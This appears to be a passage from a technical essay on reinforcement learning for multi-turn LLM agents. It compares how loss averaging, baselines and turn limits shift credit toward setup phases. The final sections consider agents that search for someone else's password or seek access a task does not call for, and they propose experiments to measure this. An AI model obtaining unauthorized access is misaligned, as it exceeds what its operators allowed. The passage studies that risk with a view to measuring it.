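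According to the documentation, weak penalties on long failures teach the agent to take more turns. In the simplified model of response length, however, failures get longer only if their lengths differ. Most failures in WebGym run out of turns, so on tasks with the same turn limit, these failures have the same length.

### Separate credit for each turn

An agent trainer can also give up the shared advantage. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GAGPO*, estimate a separate advantage for each turn by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. For each state $s$, they average the discounted rewards of all turns in the group that start from it. This average, $\bar V(s)$, estimates how promising the state is. The advantage of turn $t$ is then

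$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\,\bar V(s_{t+1})-\bar V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1},$$

with $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.8$. A turn gets credit for leading to a more promising state, and part of any later surprise flows back to it. The program then standardizes the advantages within the group. The method also applies GSPO's probability ratio to each turn, which divides the gradient by the length of the turn. If all turns had equal advantages, our 40 setup turns would again get 95 percent of the weight.

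The turns in an episode usually don't have equal advantages, and a long setup may receive almost no credit. Suppose four attempts share only their starting state. Two succeed, after 5 and 42 turns, and two fail. A final reward of 1, discounted back to the start, is worth $0.95^4=0.81$ for the short success and $0.95^{41}=0.12$ for the long one. The mean of the four is 0.23, so the first turns get advantages of +0.58, −0.11, −0.23 and −0.23. Every later turn gets zero because only one attempt visits each later state. The estimated value of such a state is that attempt's own discounted reward, so the two values in $\delta_t$ cancel. The only nonzero advantage in the long success is therefore the negative one on its first turn, which discourages the agent from starting the setup.

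The discount causes the minus sign. With $\gamma=1$, both successes would have an advantage of +0.5 on their first turn. The zeros come from the lack of shared states. Zhu and colleagues tested the method in two environments with standardized text, where exact matching can identify identical states. A coding agent's logs and error messages would probably match less often.

The environments are ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds. GiGPO is an earlier method that also compares turns taken from the same state.

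| Model | Environment | GRPO | GiGPO | GAGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 70.3 | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| | WebShop | 66.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 73.2 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| | WebShop | 66.8 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

Zhu and colleagues ran all three methods with the same training settings, which makes the comparison fairer than most. GAGPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld, more than 22 points for both models, is far larger than the differences between averaging rules in mathematics. But the comparison changes the advantages and the probability ratio together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by turn length.

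Some systems don't train on the setup. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an orchestrator model can create sub-agents and delegate work to them. The sub-agents stay frozen during training, and the loss excludes their tokens. If our agent delegated its whole setup with a 50-token instruction, the setup's share of the weight under token averaging would fall from 50 to 2.4 percent. The update would reinforce the decision to delegate, but not the way the sub-agent installed the packages or obtained its access.

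### Baselines that depend on length

The reward baseline can also depend on length. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which announces a coding model trained from the open-weight model Kimi K3, describes a length-weighted reward baseline that the company has used since SWE-1.6. Cognition reports that this baseline makes training significantly more stable, and Schwab says its purpose is to reduce variance.

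A standard calculation shows why length could matter. As long as the baseline $b$ is independent of the episode, it doesn't affect the expected update, so we can choose it to make the noise as small as possible. This means minimizing $\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|S\|^2\big]$, where $S$ is the episode's score. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}\approx\frac{\sum_i L_iR_i}{\sum_i L_i}.$$

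The approximation assumes that the squared size of the score grows in proportion to length, which roughly agrees with the measurements in VL Norm on 128 responses. Longer episodes then get more weight in the baseline because they contribute more noise.

If half of the episodes succeed and their lengths match WebGym's averages, the length-weighted baseline is 5.1/(5.1 + 12.5), or 0.29, instead of 0.5. Successes get an advantage of +0.71 and failures get −0.29, and the quantity we minimized falls by about 18 percent. When failures are longer than successes, as in many agent tasks, this baseline reinforces successful episodes, including their setup, more strongly and penalizes each token of a failure less.

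In the group of four coding attempts, where the successes had 1,000 and 200 tokens and the failures 200 and 600, the length-weighted baseline is 0.6. Successes then have an advantage of +0.4 and failures −0.6. Under token averaging, the total positive weight (0.4 × 1,200) and the total negative weight (0.6 × 800) are both 480. Balanced Aggregation achieves the same balance by changing the averaging rule. The drawback of both methods is that the weights on an opening token shared by all four attempts no longer cancel. With the length-weighted baseline, they sum to 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.4 before division by the token count.

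Under sequence averaging, the noise calculation would weight rewards by $1/L_i$ instead, but there the baseline also affects the expected direction of the update.

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar baseline with turns as the unit. It trains teams of language-model agents with different roles, such as a planner and a searcher. Some agents act once in an episode and others many times. The method pools all of an agent's turns across the group and computes that agent's mean reward and standard deviation from them, so an episode's reward counts once for each turn the agent took in it. If a search agent acts once in a successful episode and four times in a failed one, its mean reward is 0.2 rather than 0.5. AsyncWebRL instead takes one reward per episode before computing the mean.

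The difference is large for an agent that the team calls mainly when something goes wrong. Suppose the team succeeds in 90 percent of its episodes, but only half of the turns taken by an agent that repairs broken installations are successful. With the team's mean and standard deviation, this agent's successful turns get an advantage of +0.33 and its failed ones −3. With its own statistics, they get +1 and −1. The average squared advantage is 4.6 times as large with the team's statistics as with the agent's own. Feng and colleagues attribute the sudden jumps in gradient size they saw under GRPO to such mismatches.

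Their method raised average accuracy over GRPO by 5.6 percentage points on mathematics and 15.2 on multi-turn search. This comparison tests the baseline and the scaling. As printed, the objective averages over turns but uses the probability ratio of each whole turn, without dividing by the turn's length. Long turns therefore keep their larger weight, and setup would have 50 percent of the weight in our example.

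### Token averaging and a loss of tool use

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, report an experiment in which the averaging rule did affect an agent's behaviour. Their method samples one episode per task instead of a group. Workers submit each episode when it ends, and the trainer collects the next 128 into a batch, using their mean reward as the baseline. The loss is averaged over the tokens of each episode (sequence averaging).

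The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. After 900 updates, they continued training from the same checkpoint in two separate runs of about 150 updates each, one with sequence averaging and one with token averaging.

| | Reward | Tokens per response | Tool calls | Responses at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 0.430 | 2,573 | 3.87 | 18.8% |
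| Sequence averaging | 0.477 | 2,518 | 4.01 | 17.2% |
| Token averaging | 0.403 | 3,947 | 2.18 | 45.3% |

With token averaging, the model wrote about 50% more text but made just over half as many tool calls, so its calls per 1,000 tokens fell from 1.5 to 0.55. This is the opposite of what we would expect if sequence averaging mainly diluted the reinforcement of long, tool-using episodes.

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the balance of weights. Under token averaging, the weights in a batch add up to the covariance between reward and length, divided by the mean length. If half of the episodes succeed after 2,000 tokens and half fail after 4,000, the sum is −500/3,000, or −0.17, so failures outweigh successes. A group baseline partly prevents this when attempts at the same task have similar lengths, because their weights cancel within the group. A batch mean can't, because hard tasks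 tend to produce both longer attempts and more failures.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A surplus of negative weight doesn't change the expected direction of the update, so the collapse must involve something the expectation leaves out, such as noise or episodes sampled from an older version of the model. A third run combining token averaging with a length-weighted baseline would have helped test the explanation. That baseline makes the weights sum to zero without changing the averaging rule, so a stable run would point to the imbalance as the cause. The published comparison also shows only one continuation per rule.

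Training with token averaging doesn't always collapse on agent tasks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used DAPO on a coding agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, after fine-tuning it on successful attempts. Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, rose from 11 to 39 percent. This improvement came from the whole recipe and can't be attributed to the averaging rule alone, but it shows that token averaging can work over many turns, at least with groups of attempts.

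Tool use also disappeared in an ablation that kept sequence averaging but removed the negative advantages. After 700 updates, that model made no tool calls and reached 9.8 percent accuracy, compared with 3.30 calls and 36.2 percent for the full method. This may be because sequence averaging without a baseline maximizes reward per token. Suppose a solution with tools takes 2,500 tokens and is correct 36 percent of the time, while a direct answer takes 500 tokens and is correct 10 percent of the time. The direct answer then averages 0.0002 reward per token and the solution with tools 0.00014, so the update would favour answering directly. It would discourage a setup phase in the same way, because setup lengthens an episode before any reward.

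The model trained with GRPO also stopped calling the tool after 600 updates in the same framework, while the one trained with FlashREINFORCE made 3.25 calls per episode and scored 6.7 points higher on average. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the GRPO model still made 1.19 calls per episode, compared with 1.94 for FlashREINFORCE. These runs differ in their baselines and sampling, so we can't tell from them how much averaging contributed.

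### Episodes that run out of time

Limits on turns, tokens or time are especially likely to cut off long setups. Zhu and colleagues stop episodes after 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, so our 42-turn agent would fit within the ALFWorld limit but not the WebShop one. Environment replies can also use up a token limit, even though they have no weight in the loss, so an agent that reads long files may have to stop after writing very little.

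If the turn limit stops an agent at turn 41, just before it finishes the task, a reward function that checks only the result gives it zero. The 40 turns of useful preparation get the same negative advantage as 40 turns of aimless searching. Sequence averaging spreads this penalty over the whole episode, while pooling all turns increases it, because episodes that hit the limit have the most turns.

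The alternative is to mask episodes that hit the limit, as DAPO does with truncated responses. Suppose an agent that starts with setup would succeed 80 percent of the time without a limit, but the limit cuts off 60 percent of these episodes, regardless of how well they are going, so it succeeds only 32 percent of the time. An agent that skips setup always finishes and succeeds 50 percent of the time. If cut-off episodes count as failures, even an unbiased update makes setup less likely. If the program instead masks them after computing the advantages, and the agent chooses both options equally often, the baseline is 0.41. Setup then contributes an average of 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.41), or +0.16, and skipping it contributes 0.50 − 0.41, or +0.09. The update therefore makes setup more likely.

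The right outcome depends on where the agent will be used. If users impose the same limit, an agent that runs out of time has failed them, and the penalty is appropriate. If the limit exists only to save computing power during training, the penalty trains the agent to avoid preparation that would have helped. Masking prevents this, but it also removes the penalty for searching without end.

Long episodes have a further disadvantage in asynchronous training because the model may change several times before they finish. Hu and colleagues correct the probability of each token for this change, but they don't correct for the change in how likely the model is to reach the later states. Their bound on the remaining error grows with the square of the number of tokens. FlashREINFORCE discards an entire episode when the model's token probabilities have changed too much on average. In one experiment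 on mathematics, it discarded only 0.13 percent of episodes, so it probably removed few long ones.

### What experiments measure about setup

None of these experiments tests whether an agent gathers more information, builds more tools or obtains more access under one averaging rule than another. The tool-call counts from FlashREINFORCE come closest, but they don't distinguish calls that compute the answer from calls that prepare for later work.

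Cognition publishes a measure of setup, the number of steps before a model's first real edit. On 100 coding tasks, with three runs per task, the median was 18 steps for SWE-2 at its medium effort level and 48 for the earlier SWE-1.7. Average episode length also fell, from 127 steps to 53, so the steps before the first edit remained roughly a third of the episode.

The two models differ in their base model and training data, so the change can't be attributed to averaging or to the baseline. SWE-2's training also penalizes length directly. Its reward is $R=S-\lambda_eC$, where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the cost of the episode, and $\lambda_e$ is the weight on that cost at each effort level. A setup phase that adds 0.05 to $\lambda_eC$ raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Cognition believes that the cost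 penalty and the model's better judgment about which files matter both helped to produce the new behaviour.

Counting steps before the first edit would not distinguish permitted access from unauthorized access. In one case Cognition describes, SWE-2 found a tool connection unavailable and reconstructed the data from Slack messages it was already allowed to read. An agent that found someone else's password instead might take the same number of steps. Capability benchmarks such as ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, measure how well a model can break into a system, but not how often it would try when the task doesn't call for it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that SWE-2.1 solved 27.3 percent of ExploitGym, up from 12.1 percent for SWE-2.

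A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same tasks and change only the averaging rule, with matched update sizes and several random seeds per rule. The rules would include averaging within turns, which, by the arithmetic, should shift the most credit towards setup. The researchers would measure how often the agent starts a setup phase separately from how long it continues, and label each step by what it does, such as reading files, installing software or requesting permissions. They should also count refused attempts to gain access. Preparation should be necessary in some test tasks and useless in others, to show whether the agent has learned when to prepare or prepares by habit.

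The clearest comparison would recreate the two invented cases described earlier, with one set of tasks where failed setups crash early and another where they run to the turn limit. Sequence averaging should change the agent's use of setup in opposite directions in the two sets, while constant normalization should have the same effect in both. With 1,000 test episodes per run, a rise in password searches from 5 to 8 percent would be 2.7 times its standard error. This standard error reflects only the randomness of the test episodes, so the difference would also have to recur across training seeds.
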